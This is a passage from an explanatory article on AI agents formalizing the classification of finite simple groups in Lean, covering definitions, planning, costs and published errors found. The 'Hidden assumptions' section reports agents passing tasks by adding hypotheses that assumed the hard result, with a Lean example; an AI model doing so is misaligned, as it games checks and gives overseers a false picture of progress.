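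These rules do not require anyone to read a definition before it enters the library. Tau Ceti's description calls AI-formalized definitions "a priori, untrustworthy." The project's maintainers expect trust to develop as more theorems build on the definitions and connect them with other parts of mathematics. They are also working on tools for auditing long chains of definitions.

It is unclear whether Axiom found the statement in Tau Ceti or contributed it. Tau Ceti's rules allow both. Its maintainers encourage people with ambitious projects to send the foundational material to the library and publish the main result separately. This matches what happened here, since the statement is in Tau Ceti and the proof is in Axiom's own repository. Who wrote the statement matters because an easier statement benefits whoever has to prove it, and AI agents that control the definitions could make it easier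 without anyone intending it. This would not be a concern if others had written the statement beforehand.

Some leading users of Lean had wanted more human control. In the 2024 discussion that Wu started, the mathematician Johan Commelin argued that people should write the statement by hand even if AI might do the proofs. Ten days before Axiom's announcement, he, Buzzard and five others returned to the general issue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard et al. 2026). They support large-scale formalization but warn that a badly done effort would probably cause lasting damage. They object in particular to formalizing everything as quickly as possible.

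### Ways to define a sporadic group

For most of the infinite families, one definition covers every field and matrix size. Each sporadic group needs its own definition, and there are several ways to write it.

The most direct is to give a few permutations that generate the group. For M₁₁, the smallest sporadic group, two are enough. Number eleven points from 0 to 10 and let

a = (0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10) and b = (2 6 10 7)(3 9 4 5).

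The permutation a moves every point to the next and 10 back to 0. The permutation b sends 2 to 6, 6 to 10, 10 to 7 and 7 to 2, moves the points 3, 9, 4 and 5 in a second cycle, and fixes 0, 1 and 8. M₁₁ consists of everything that combinations of a and b can produce. In Lean, the definition takes three lines:

```lean
import Mathlib
open Equiv

def a : Perm (Fin 11) := c[0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10]
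def b : Perm (Fin 11) := c[2, 6, 10, 7] * c[3, 9, 4, 5]
def M11 : Subgroup (Perm (Fin 11)) := Subgroup.closure {a, b}
```

The group is finite, since there are only 11! permutations of eleven points, but its definition doesn't show that it has 7,920 elements. That number can be found by applying a and b repeatedly to the set {2, 6, 7, 8, 10}, which produces only 66 of the 462 sets of five points. Any four of the eleven points lie together in exactly one of these 66 sets. (The numbers match, since there are 330 sets of four points and each of the 66 sets contains five of them.) Such an arrangement is called a Steiner system, and M₁₁ is its full symmetry group. An element of M₁₁ can take any four points to any other four in any order, and only the identity fixes four points, so M₁₁ has 11 · 10 · 9 · 8 = 7,920 elements.

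This gives a second definition of M₁₁, as the group of permutations that preserve the Steiner system. Höhn uses a third, which starts from the binary Golay code, a set of 4,096 strings of 24 zeros and ones, any two of which differ in at least eight places. The permutations of the 24 places that preserve the code form the sporadic group M₂₄. Those that also preserve a chosen string in the code with twelve ones form M₁₂, and M₁₁ is the subgroup of M₁₂ that fixes one of the places where that string has a one. This definition takes longer to set up, but the same construction provides all five Mathieu groups. Mathematicians treat the three definitions as interchangeable, but doing so in Lean requires a proof that the resulting groups are isomorphic.

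A presentation defines a group by generators and the equations they satisfy. For example, A₅ is the group with generators x and y and the relations

x² = y³ = (xy)⁵ = 1.

A presentation is short, but it is hard to see which group it defines. Changing the exponent 5 to 4 gives the rotation group of the cube, which has 24 elements, and changing it to 6 gives an infinite group.

This difficulty is greatest for the Monster. It has a short presentation, and in the 2024 discussion Mario Carneiro, one of the founders of Mathlib, was inclined to think that this was the right definition for the library. He said the hard part would be proving that the group is finite. The alternative is to use an object that makes finiteness easier to see, but such objects are huge. Griess constructed the Monster from an algebra of dimension 196,884, and even a single matrix of zeros and ones of that size takes up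 nearly five gigabytes.

Several sporadic groups come from the Leech lattice, a very regular arrangement of points in 24 dimensions. The Conway group Co₁ consists of the lattice's symmetries, with each symmetry treated as the same as its negative. One can construct the lattice explicitly, as Höhn does from the Golay code, or describe it by its properties and let Lean choose an object that has them. The second way is risky if the description is incomplete. The Leech lattice is the only even unimodular lattice in 24 dimensions without vectors of squared length 2. If the description omits the condition on vectors, 24 lattices fit it, and nothing determines which one Lean uses.

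### Earlier work on the statement

The first Lean statement of the classification dates from 2019. It was part of Formal Abstracts, a project to collect theorems, without their proofs, in a form that computers can read. Van Doorn wrote the statement with Hales, Jesse Han and Kody Vajjha, and presented it in *A Formal Abstract of the Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2019). In the statement, G is a finite simple group, and the conclusion is that G is cyclic of prime order, alternating, of Lie type or sporadic.

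The team defined the Mathieu groups using Steiner systems and seven other sporadic groups using the Leech lattice. It obtained the Monster from a group generated by twelve involutions, and seven more as quotients of subgroups of the Monster. It used presentations for most of the remaining six sporadic groups. It defined the groups of Lie type by combining fourteen pieces of data from algebraic geometry.

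The code replaces proofs with an axiom that makes every statement true. This saved a great deal of time, but it also meant that a failed proof could not reveal a mistake, since Lean would have accepted false statements too. Van Doorn warned that definitions that leave a choice to Lean could describe too much or too little. He also expected that a library with real proofs would have to refine the definitions and replace many existence claims with explicit constructions.

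People continued to prepare for the proof on a small scale. Students at Utrecht wrote bachelor's theses on individual sporadic groups, including one on Janko's first group. *Formalisation of the Finite Simple Conway Groups in Lean* (van der Plas, 2024) constructs the Conway groups from the Leech lattice, gives a pen-and-paper proof that Co₁ is simple, and formalizes part of that proof.

By September 2026 Höhn's atlas had gone much further, with Lean proofs of the order and simplicity of every group it constructs. Höhn specified the objects and the overall arguments, and an OpenAI coding agent wrote the Lean code. The theorems about M₁₁ depend on 5,868 lines of the atlas, and those about the Fischer group Fi₂₃ on 34,249. The definitions behind Tau Ceti's entire statement are short by comparison. The atlas neither proves nor assumes that the list of simple groups is complete.

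Höhn also inspected the compiled statements for mistakes that Lean would not report. He checked, for example, that the theorems about a group's order and its simplicity concern the same group, that q is the size of the field being used, and that no condition on the parameters assumes the conclusion. Authors disagree about whether q in a twisted family such as ²Aᵣ(q) means the size of the larger or the smaller of two fields, so combining a formula from one book with a definition from another can produce the wrong groups.

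### What a proof reveals about its statement

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. He wrote in November 2026 that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups. No named expert seems to have published a careful check in the weeks since. The proof is better evidence against some kinds of mistake than others, as the short list of groups below order 1,000 shows.

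Suppose the list omits PSL₂(7), a simple group with 168 elements, and no other entry has 168 elements. Then the statement that every finite simple group is on the list is false, so it cannot be proved.

A wrong entry usually has the same effect. An author might write `PSL₂ (ZMod 8)` for PSL₂(8), by analogy with the entries for 7 and 11. Lean accepts this, but the integers modulo 8 are not a field, and the expression defines a group with 96 elements that is not simple. The list then lacks the real PSL₂(8), which has 504 elements. Similarly, swapping the last two numbers in the definition of the sporadic group M₁₁, so that b ends in (3 9 5 4), makes the two permutations generate A₁₁, which has 19,958,400 elements. A test for simplicity alone would not catch this error, because A₁₁ is simple. But the list now contains A₁₁ twice and lacks M₁₁, so the classification is unprovable.

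By contrast, the theorem remains true if the author adds a superfluous entry such as S₅ to the short list, because it applies only to simple groups and S₅ is not simple. Even the proof stays almost the same. This mistake is easy to make with the full list. Groupprops' *Classification of finite simple groups* notes that many of the families contain a few small groups that are not simple. A statement that fails to exclude them is untidy but still correct.

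A definition that is too loose is a more serious problem, because it makes the theorem easier to prove. If the entry for PSL₂(7) required only that G have 168 elements, the statement would still be true but would no longer specify how those elements multiply. A similar entry for order 20,160 would not even identify G, since two different simple groups have that order. In the worst case, if "of Lie type" meant any group of matrices over a finite field, the classification would take only a few lines to prove. Multiplying by an element of a group only rearranges the group, so every group with n elements is isomorphic to a group of n × n matrices with entries 0 and 1. Axiom's proof is 43.1 million lines long, so its statement is probably not trivial in this way, but one of the families could still be defined too loosely.

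So the proof guarantees that no simple group is missing, but not that every entry is as precise as it should be. We can say more about the sporadic groups if the formal list has 26 sporadic entries, each defining one particular group, and the families are correct. The proof shows that all 26 sporadic groups are on the list. Since they are all different and none belongs to an infinite family, each must have its own sporadic entry, which leaves no room for a wrong or superfluous one. Some names could still be mixed up. For example, the theorem would still hold if the definitions of Co₂ and Co₃ were swapped.

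Buzzard's argument is therefore strongest for the definitions that nobody he had met had checked. It is weaker for the sixteen families of Lie type, where a definition covers infinitely many groups and could let in too many. If a loose definition of a family included a sporadic group, the theorem could still be true with one of the 26 sporadic definitions wrong. Someone with limited time to read the 5,600 lines should start with the families. For the sporadic groups, the most important check is that there are 26 entries and that each stands for a single group.

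Cureton and colleagues state that every finite simple group is on the list, but not the converse, that every group on the list is simple. Their statement does cover existence, in the sense that the code constructs each group on the list. In 2024, Commelin pointed out that the Formal Abstracts statement also omitted the converse and contained only the hard half of the classification. He suggested proving the converse as a warm-up, and Wu added that one would also have to prove the groups finite.

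Proving the other half for Tau Ceti's definitions would also be a good way to check them. By the classification, no other simple group has the same order as a sporadic group, so if an entry is proved in Lean to be simple and to have the right order, it must be the intended group. This would catch the mistake that turns M₁₁ into A₁₁ and any mix-up of names.

Much of the work for this test has already been done. Höhn's atlas includes fifteen sporadic groups, and he lists a separate public repository with Lean proofs of order and simplicity for fourteen, two of which the atlas lacks. Together they cover 17 of the 26 sporadic groups. Proving in Lean that one of these groups is isomorphic to the matching entry in Tau Ceti would establish that entry's order and simplicity. The remaining nine, including the Monster, would need new proofs.

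## Running the AI agents and measuring the effort

Axiom's project began on 1 October 2026, when the company opened a Slack channel for it. The first agents started work the next day, according to 机器之心. If 2 October counts as the first day, the 24th day was 25 October, the day before the announcement.

The agents built on Mathlib, Tau Ceti, and about 1.2 million lines from an earlier project, Qiuzhen-CFSG. That project apparently comes from the Tsinghua University team that formalized the Feit–Thompson and Bender theorems, since Qiuzhen is the name of Tsinghua's mathematics college. Its lines make up less than 3% of the 43.1 million total, but they covered some of the hardest early material.

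### The blueprint

A blueprint is a plan of the definitions, the statements and the dependencies between them. Lean users were writing blueprints before AI could do the proofs. The one for the first phase of a human project on Fermat's Last Theorem is 86 pages long. For the classification, Cureton and colleagues show the initial blueprint as a map in which statements from the 139 source works lead to 108 milestones. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians also divided the work into about 380 tasks.

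The theorem about A₅ from the discussion of involution centralizers is small enough to plan in full. It concerns a finite simple group G in which the centralizer of every involution is a Klein four-group, and a blueprint for it could have five steps:

1. A Sylow 2-subgroup V of G is a Klein four-group.
2. The normalizer N of V has 12 elements, and all involutions of G are conjugate.
3. Every coset of N contains exactly three involutions.
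4. N has at most five cosets.
5. G is isomorphic to A₅.

Each step uses the statements of earlier steps but not their proofs, so five agents can work at once. For example, the agent on step 4 can assume step 3 while another agent proves it. Lean allows this because it accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof. The finished theorem must not contain any uses of `sorry`.

This only works if the statements fit together. Suppose step 3 of the plan says "at most three involutions", which is true and easier to prove, but step 4 needs exactly three. Both agents could finish their work and the proof would still have a gap.

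It is often hard to choose the right statement of a result in the classification. For example, if a blueprint gave the Gorenstein–Walter theorem only for simple groups, later agents would have a theorem that does not apply to the subgroups they are studying. The blueprint required choices like this for results from 139 works, which do not always use the same definitions. One day is very little time for that, so Axiom probably prepared part of the blueprint before October or had AI draft it.

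The individual tasks were large. Dividing 15,000 pages among 380 tasks gives about 40 pages per task, more than the average article in the original proof. The average task took about 113,000 lines of Lean.

### Claiming, proving and merging

The tasks were GitHub Issues, the numbered tickets that programmers use to track work on shared code. Agents claimed tickets to work on. Some agents broke theorems into parts, some searched for results that the project could reuse, and others wrote Lean proofs. If an agent needed a theorem that nobody had proved yet, it could hand that theorem to another agent as a new task. Finished proofs went into a shared repository.

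AxiomProver coordinated all this. An earlier version took part in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, in December 2025. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes that version as an autonomous system of several agents, which solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days. Its proofs of the first three problems are 556 to 1,333 lines long and took two to three hours each. An average task in the classification is about 85 times as long as the longest of these proofs.

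According to 机器之心, AxiomProver used a mix of models that Axiom kept adjusting, and the company has not disclosed which ones. This makes it impossible to tell how much of the result came from the underlying models and how much from the system around them. By contrast, Anthropic disclosed that it used a single general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, for its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

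Other agents merged code and reviewed statements, which the kernel cannot do. A wrong intermediate statement cannot make the final theorem wrong, because a false statement cannot be proved and one that is too weak makes a later proof fail. Reviewing intermediate statements therefore mostly saves time. Only the definitions behind the final statement need to be reviewed for correctness.

### Hidden assumptions

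The agents soon found a way of finishing tasks without doing the work. An agent would add a hypothesis to a theorem and then prove the theorem with its help. Here is an example of how that can happen:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem even_order {G : Type*} [Group G] [Finite G] [IsSimpleGroup G]
    (nonabelian : ¬ ∀ a b : G, a * b = b * a)
    (h : Odd (Nat.card G) → IsSolvable G) :
    Even (Nat.card G) := by
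  by_contra odd
  exact nonabelian (IsSimpleGroup.comm_iff_isSolvable.mpr
    (h (Nat.not_even_iff_odd.mp odd)))
```

This three-line proof that every non-abelian finite simple group has even order assumes the hard part, because its hypothesis `h` is the Feit–Thompson theorem for G. Lean rightly accepts the code, since the conclusion follows from the hypotheses. The code also contains no `sorry`, so a search for unfinished proofs would not find the problem.

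Several milestones that seemed complete turned out to rest on assumptions of this kind, and Axiom deleted tens of thousands of lines that depended on them. The agents could write that much in about an hour at the project's average speed, so the bigger problem was that the plan had shown progress that hadn't been made.

A rule against extra hypotheses would not have worked. The classification is a proof by minimal counterexample, so many of its theorems legitimately assume that all smaller simple groups are on the list. A reviewer has to distinguish this assumption, which the last step of the proof removes, from one that an agent added because it could not complete a proof.

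### Slow builds and a slow day

Lean's checks also fell behind. When someone changes a basic theorem, Lean may have to recheck every file that depends on it, and the number of such files grew by the hour. Axiom's engineers added a shared cache of results so that agents didn't have to repeat finished checks, and ran more checks in parallel. According to 虎嗅网, the engineers had to rebuild this infrastructure while the agents were running.

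Anthropic had run into the same problem a month or two earlier and avoided much of it by using Prove2Me. Tianyi Peng and Shuze Chen of DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, built this platform with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. It stores each theorem's statement and proof in separate files. Other proofs that use the theorem need only its statement, so an agent can rewrite the theorem's proof without making Lean recheck anything else.

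On 10 October a message in Axiom's Slack channel read "WE PROVED MONSTER IS SIMPLE." The agents had also formalized the Monster's existence, using Griess's algebra. Axiom's proof also helps with the converse of the classification, because neither Höhn's atlas nor the other public repository covers the Monster.

Three days later, on 13 October, dozens of agents kept producing code all day, but the project completed only one milestone. It needed to average between four and five a day to finish 108 milestones in 24 days.

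Each remaining theorem was so large that it contained many unsolved smaller problems. An agent could prove one lemma after another without anyone knowing how many were still missing. Axiom divided the work into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how the pieces would combine to give the original theorem. In Lean, an agent can make this explanation precise by proving that lemmas A, B and C imply the theorem. The bad proof of `even_order` had the same form, but now the hypotheses are on the list of open tasks.

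Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed for a similar reason. After some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me solved this with a graph of all the statements and their dependencies, which agents used to choose what to prove next. It also kept a plain-language description of each statement so that agents could find and reuse one another's results. Both companies' agents could prove difficult lemmas, but at first neither company had a reliable record of which lemmas the final theorem still needed. A project of this size should have one before the agents start.

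### The people involved

Cureton and colleagues list 31 contributors, including Axiom's founder, Carina Hong, who is the principal investigator. They credit eight people with mathematical contributions and 26 with engineering, counting four in both groups. The mathematicians dealt with obstacles the agents could not get past, and the engineers kept the system running.

The large share of engineers makes sense, since caching, merging and tracking tasks were as much trouble as the mathematics. Some of the most useful help came from outside the company, when Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who helped write the second-generation proof, about a faulty argument in the published literature. Few people know that literature as well, and a similar project would need advisers with the same command of its own subject.

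Anthropic's team did much less. It reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by suggesting that the agents finish a theorem of Mazur soon.

If all 31 contributors to the classification had worked on nothing else for 24 days, without a day off, they would have put in 744 working days, or a little over three work-years. The real figure for October is probably lower, and it excludes the Tsinghua team's contribution and the years of work on Lean, Mathlib and AxiomProver.

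### The cost of the run

The press reports do not give a price for the run, but one can roughly estimate it. Anthropic's agents produced about six billion output tokens (the fragments of words and code that a model writes) for 13 million lines, or about 460 tokens a line. A line of Lean has far fewer tokens than that, so most of the output must have been reasoning, messages and failed attempts. At the same rate, the classification would have needed about 20 billion output tokens. That would cost $20,000 for each dollar charged per million tokens, or $200,000 at $10 per million.

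AxiomProver's token use at the Putnam suggests a much higher figure. It used 7, 6 and 8 million tokens on the first three problems, or 6,000 to 11,000 per line of the finished proofs. At that rate, 43.1 million lines would take several hundred billion tokens and cost several million dollars at the same price.

The lower estimate is probably more accurate. At the Putnam, AxiomProver had to find the proofs itself, whereas most proofs in the classification were already on paper, and models had improved in the meantime. Neither estimate includes the cost of the text that the agents read, the computers that ran Lean or staff salaries. Axiom, which had raised $200 million in March, could afford even the higher estimate.

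Smaller projects can be very cheap. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, using Prove2Me and three personal Claude subscriptions.

### Figures that seem to disagree

Several pairs of numbers for the project differ because they count different things or describe different stages. The initial blueprint has 108 milestones, while the project's website gives 100 for the finished proof. Axiom's plan changed during the work, so the team probably merged some milestones or found them unnecessary.

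The statements in the initial blueprint come from 139 works. The website's total of 715 papers and books covers the whole project. That is more than the usual count of just over 500 articles for the original proof, so it presumably includes works that the agents consulted later, textbooks and other background reading. The total does not mean that the agents formalized all 715 works in full.

The best figure for the size of the code is 43.1 million lines. 虎嗅网 also writes of more than 40 million, which is the same number rounded down. Axiom's post on the classification is dated 26 October, but its post on the Stacks Project puts the release on 27 October.

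### What a line count measures

Forty-three million lines in 24 days is an average of 1.8 million lines a day, or about 21 a second. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about four years to read it all.

Huxiu (虎嗅网) calls the formalization the largest open-source software project in history, ahead of the Linux kernel and the Chromium browser. This may be true by line count, but the comparison isn't useful, because people have to maintain most of the code in an operating system, while nobody needs to reread a Lean proof once Lean's kernel has accepted it.

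The number of lines also depends heavily on style. The earlier theorem `inverse_undoes` had a proof that consisted of one name from Mathlib. This version proves the same thing:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem inverse_undoes_long {G : Type*} [Group G] (a b : G) :
    a⁻¹ * (a * b) = b := by
  have h₁ : a⁻¹ * (a * b) = a⁻¹ * a * b := (mul_assoc a⁻¹ a b).symm
  have h₂ : a⁻¹ * a = 1 := inv_mul_cancel a
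  have h₃ : a⁻¹ * a * b = 1 * b := by rw [h₂]
  have h₄ : 1 * b = b := one_mul b
  rw [h₁, h₃, h₄]
```

Each `have` states an intermediate fact and proves it. The proof is correct and easy to follow, but it has more than three times as many lines as the short version and adds no mathematics. Testa (2026) warns in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that directly translating ordinary mathematical writing produces "walls of haves" like this one. He regards short proofs as a sign of good code, because they are possible only if the library already contains the right lemmas.

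Mathlib averages about six lines per theorem or definition, compared with 21 per declaration in the classification. Harder theorems account for some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from the way agents write. Agents working in parallel may also prove the same small lemma many times without noticing.

Hales describes a sphere-packing proof that was pruned to two fifths of its original length. The same reduction would leave about 17 million lines of the classification, seven times the size of Mathlib, but how far the code would shrink is unknown.

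Line counts still give a rough idea of how much storage and computing time a project needs, and this project has too many lines for people to check by reading.

### Earlier formalizations

The largest pre-AI formalizations took many years. Georges Gonthier led a team that formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) between 2006 and 2012. The team followed a revised proof in two books instead of the original paper. Hales and his collaborators completed their formalization of the Kepler conjecture in 2014. They also had to verify large computer calculations in the original proof.

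| Project | People | Time | Lines | Pages of the original proof | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem, 2012 | 15 authors | 6 years | about 150,000 | 255 | 600 |
| Kepler conjecture, 2014 | 22 authors | 11 years (20 work-years) | about 500,000 | about 250, plus computer programs | 2,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | a small team and dozens of agents | 11 days | 13 million | 129 | 100,000 |
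| Classification, 2026 | 31 contributors and dozens of agents | 24 days | 43.1 million | about 15,000 | 2,900 |

The last column is the least reliable. Andrew Wiles's 129 pages on Fermat's Last Theorem cite a lot of earlier mathematics that Mathlib did not have, and the agents had to formalize that too. They also worked from Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified account of the proof. The pages of the Feit–Thompson paper and the classification contain much more of the argument.

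At the Kepler project's speed of about 12 pages per work-year, people would have needed about 1,200 work-years to formalize the classification. Counting lines instead of pages gives about 1,700. Both figures are rough, because the Kepler team spent much of its time on calculations and people would have written shorter proofs than the agents did. But a hundred specialists would probably have needed more than ten years.

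Axiom's project covered 60 times as many pages as the Feit–Thompson formalization in about a ninetieth of the time, so the agents' advantage in speed cannot all come from writing longer code.

### Why the classification suited agents

In the discussion that Wu started, Buzzard called the classification's arguments "far more low level" than those for Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof of the A₅ theorem, for example, uses subgroups, cosets and conjugation, which students meet in a first course on groups, and then counts involutions. Much of the classification continues in this way for thousands of pages, with harder counting and many more cases.

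For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents first had to build whole theories. One of Peng's few instructions to them was that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", which meant constructing a geometric object, the Jacobian, in the general language of schemes. An awkward definition of such an object makes every later theorem about it harder to prove. A long argument about finite groups depends less on early decisions, and an agent can often finish one case without knowing how other agents have handled the next.

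Length is also less of a problem for agents than for people. Agents can work through many similar cases without getting bored, and the kernel checks each proof immediately. The company can add more agents as long as there are separate cases to work on. Extra agents don't help until someone has divided the problem, as the slow day in October showed.

The hard part for the agents was combining articles written decades apart, because a theorem in one article might require a condition that another had dropped. Each author could rely on readers who knew what the others had meant, but an agent has to work that out from the article itself or the articles it cites.

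The text was also sometimes wrong. When an agent fails to prove a published lemma, it may need more time or the lemma may be false, and more failed attempts will not show which. To disprove the lemma, the agent has to look for a counterexample.

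## Finding and repairing errors in the published proof

Group theorists knew long before 2026 that the written proof had gaps. In June 1972 Gorenstein presented a plan for completing the classification, which 机器之心 counts as 16 steps. The work went so quickly that in 1976 Jonathan Alperin wrote to Walter Feit of the feeling "that the ball game is over" (letter reproduced by Remmert and Waldecker). By about 1980 the community agreed that the proof was done, and in 1983 Gorenstein announced its completion.

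One large case, the quasithin groups, was still unfinished when the proof was announced in 1983. Geoffrey Mason had treated part of the case in an unpublished manuscript, but finishing it took far more work than expected. Aschbacher and Smith published the missing proof in 2004.

The classification left out a case because of a mistake about the covers of the sporadic group M₂₂. The work on standard components has to treat every quasisimple group, including the covers of each simple group S, which are the quasisimple groups whose quotient by their centre is S. The largest cover of M₂₂ has a cyclic centre, and M₂₂ has one cover for each divisor of that centre's order. Burgoyne and Fong published the order as 3 in 1966 and revised it to 6 in 1968, but Mazet showed in 1979 that it is 12. Anyone working from 6 would miss the covers whose centres have order 4 and 12. Harada and Solomon supplied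 the missing case in 2008. In Lean, agents that split a proof into cases by the covers of M₂₂ must also prove that the list of covers is complete, so they could not finish the proof with a wrong number.

### Why experts trusted the theorem

Gorenstein's plan divided all possible minimal counterexamples into cases, so an unknown simple group would have had to appear in one of them. Remmert and Waldecker find it hard to imagine that, without such a plan, the community would have felt certain the classification was complete. The method had also worked well for finding new groups, such as Janko's first, but by the late 1970s new ones had stopped appearing.

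Experts expected mistakes and were used to repairing them. 虎嗅网 quotes Aschbacher as saying that nobody can write a very long and complicated argument without making mistakes. The second-generation proof covered much of the same material with different arguments, and readers kept checking it. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank at least 18 people, including Alperin and Thompson, for finding errors in its volumes.

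These reasons support the theorem more strongly than they support every page of its proof. Mathematicians could in principle check each article, but hardly anyone could survey the whole proof. In 1980, the consensus among mathematicians was that the proof was finished, which was mistaken, although the list of groups they had agreed on was correct.

### What the formalization found

Axiom reports that most of the problems its agents found were minor: misprints, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses. It counts 34 noteworthy deviations, places where the formal proof had to depart from the published argument. According to Самойлова, the agents found counterexamples to published assertions in some of these cases. The most substantial deviation concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the theorem is correct but its 1986 proof was flawed.

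Errata for other works on finite groups illustrate the minor faults. *Corrections to the ATLAS of Finite Groups* lists mistakes in the standard book of tables on simple groups. One entry corrects the last maximal subgroup in part of the table for PSL₂(25). Another adds a condition missing from the construction of the group Sz(8), and the same condition is missing from the construction of Sz(32). Most of these mistakes would not mislead an expert, but an agent that copied the printed construction of Sz(8) would define the wrong set of points.

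Members of Axiom's team have also spoken of "hundreds of errors" and "100 substantive fixes". These figures and the 34 deviations probably count different things. "Hundreds of errors" matches 虎嗅网's report that the agents logged hundreds of anomalies, including every misprint. The 34 deviations are the serious entries in that log. "Fixes" seems to refer to changes to the argument, and one deviation can require several, since changing a lemma may affect every proof that uses it. Some of the 100 fixes may also have been too small to count as noteworthy, such as adding a hypothesis that holds wherever the lemma is used.

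机器之心 describes the 34 as a mixture of misprints, omitted conditions and problems that required a new derivation, whereas Axiom counts misprints among the minor faults. The two descriptions are compatible if a few of the misprints changed the mathematics.

### Three entries

One of the deviations is in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups, where a lemma states that two quantities are equal. The agents found that it fails for SL₂(5), the group of 2 × 2 matrices of determinant 1 over the field of five elements, where one quantity is 1 and the other is 2. SL₂(5) is a natural group to try because it is a 120-element cover of A₅ but differs from A₅ in ways that are easy to forget. For example, A₅ has 2-rank two, while SL₂(5) has 2-rank one because −1 is its only involution.

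Replacing the equality with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equality. So the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the cases the weaker lemma no longer handled.

The other two entries come from the Tsinghua project, whose code Axiom reused. Nie and colleagues describe an error in Bertram Huppert's textbook, in Dickson's list of the subgroups of PSL₂(q). Let q = pᶠ and d = gcd(2, q − 1). The list includes groups built from a normal subgroup of pᵐ commuting elements and a cyclic group of order t. The printed conditions on t are

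t divides (pᵐ − 1)/d and t divides pᶠ − 1.

The factor d is in the wrong place. The correct conditions are

t divides pᵐ − 1 and t divides (pᶠ − 1)/d.

One can check this in PSL₂(9), which is isomorphic to A₆. The permutations (1 2 3) and (1 2)(4 5) are even and generate a copy of S₃, with p = 3, m = 1 and t = 2. The printed conditions exclude this subgroup because they require t to divide (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and no other entry on the list includes it. The correct conditions require t to divide both 2 and 4, so they allow t = 2.

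The remaining entry is a misprint in a definition from the revised proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem. The definition concerns a maximal subgroup M and a normal subgroup H of M. One condition says that O_p′(M), the largest normal subgroup of M whose order is not divisible by p, is cyclic. It should say O_p′(H). The agents repeatedly failed to prove a proposition from the printed definition, until a person read the proposition's proof and saw that H was meant. A second book, by Thomas Peterfalvi, contains the same misprint, so comparing the two books would not have revealed it.

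### When a published step will not formalize

A failed proof attempt can mean that the lemma is false, that the translation is wrong, that an earlier result is missing or simply that the proof is long. A small false lemma shows how to tell these apart. It says that if K is a normal subgroup of G, and H is a normal subgroup of K, then H is normal in G:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem normal_in_normal {G : Type*} [Group G] (K : Subgroup G) [K.Normal]
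    (H : Subgroup K) [H.Normal] : (H.map K.subtype).Normal := by
  sorry
```

Here `H.map K.subtype` is H regarded as a subgroup of G. Lean compiles the statement with a warning about the `sorry`, but no agent will ever replace the `sorry` with a proof.

**The first step is to check the translation**, because mistranslations are common. In the Tsinghua project, reviewers sent back eleven of the fourteen sections in the first part of Peterfalvi's book after their first review. In the example, the source may have said "H char K", which is a stronger condition than normality. Agents should read the surrounding pages as well as the lemma. One of Peterfalvi's results concerns a subgroup S that he chose nine pages earlier, and its first translation left out the properties of S that the proof needed. If the translation was at fault, the corrected statement agrees with the source and the proof works.

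Two sources can also define the same term differently without either being wrong. The definition in one book on the Feit–Thompson theorem requires a property of every complement to a subgroup (roughly, every subgroup that supplies the rest of the group), while Peterfalvi's requires it of at least one. All these complements are conjugate, so the definitions are equivalent, and a short lemma connects them.

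A mistranslation can also make a theorem too easy to prove, as the hidden assumptions in Axiom's project did. The Tsinghua agents moved the conclusions of another of Peterfalvi's theorems into its hypotheses, and the mistake was discovered only when those hypotheses could not be established in a later proof that used the theorem.

**Look for a missing hypothesis.** The usual sign is a proof that works up to one particular step. In the example, conjugation by an element g of G maps K to itself, and the proof needs it to map H to itself too. The hypothesis guarantees this only when g lies in K. It would be enough if every automorphism of K (an isomorphism from K to itself) preserved H. Such a subgroup is called characteristic, which is what "char" means, and with this hypothesis the lemma is in Mathlib:

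```lean
import Mathlib

theorem characteristic_in_normal {G : Type*} [Group G] (K : Subgroup G)
    [K.Normal] (H : Subgroup K) [H.Characteristic] :
    (H.map K.subtype).Normal := inferInstance
```

Someone must then check that the new hypothesis holds wherever the proof uses the lemma. For example, it holds if H is always the core of K, because an automorphism preserves normality and the number of elements. In a real case reported by Nie and colleagues, a lemma in an appendix to Peterfalvi's book omits the necessary hypothesis that a certain group Q₁ has odd order. Peterfalvi had proved that Q₁ has odd order before he applied the lemma, so the repair changed only the lemma's statement.

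If proof attempts keep failing at the same place, the agent should search for a counterexample early. Small groups are the obvious ones to try, along with groups that behave unusually, such as SL₂(5). For example, the cube's rotation group refutes the claim that normality is transitive, because C₂ is normal in V₄ and V₄ is normal in the whole group, but C₂ is not. The agent can prove in Lean that the counterexample works, which shows that the formal statement is false. The printed lemma may still be true if it was mistranslated, so someone has to compare the two again.

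Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that people can check a counterexample in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper takes weeks.

A false lemma may claim more than later proofs need, in which case it can be weakened to what they use. If later arguments need only a chain of subgroups from H up to G, each normal in the next, the example can be weakened to state only that such a chain exists, which is true by definition. The repair works if every proof that cited the old lemma compiles with the new one. In the quasithin case one proof did not, so the team had to extend an earlier argument.

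**Finding another route** is necessary when the later proof needs the false claim, no additional hypothesis is available, and every true version is too weak. This repair takes the most work because it adds new dependencies. The Unbalanced Group Theorem required it.

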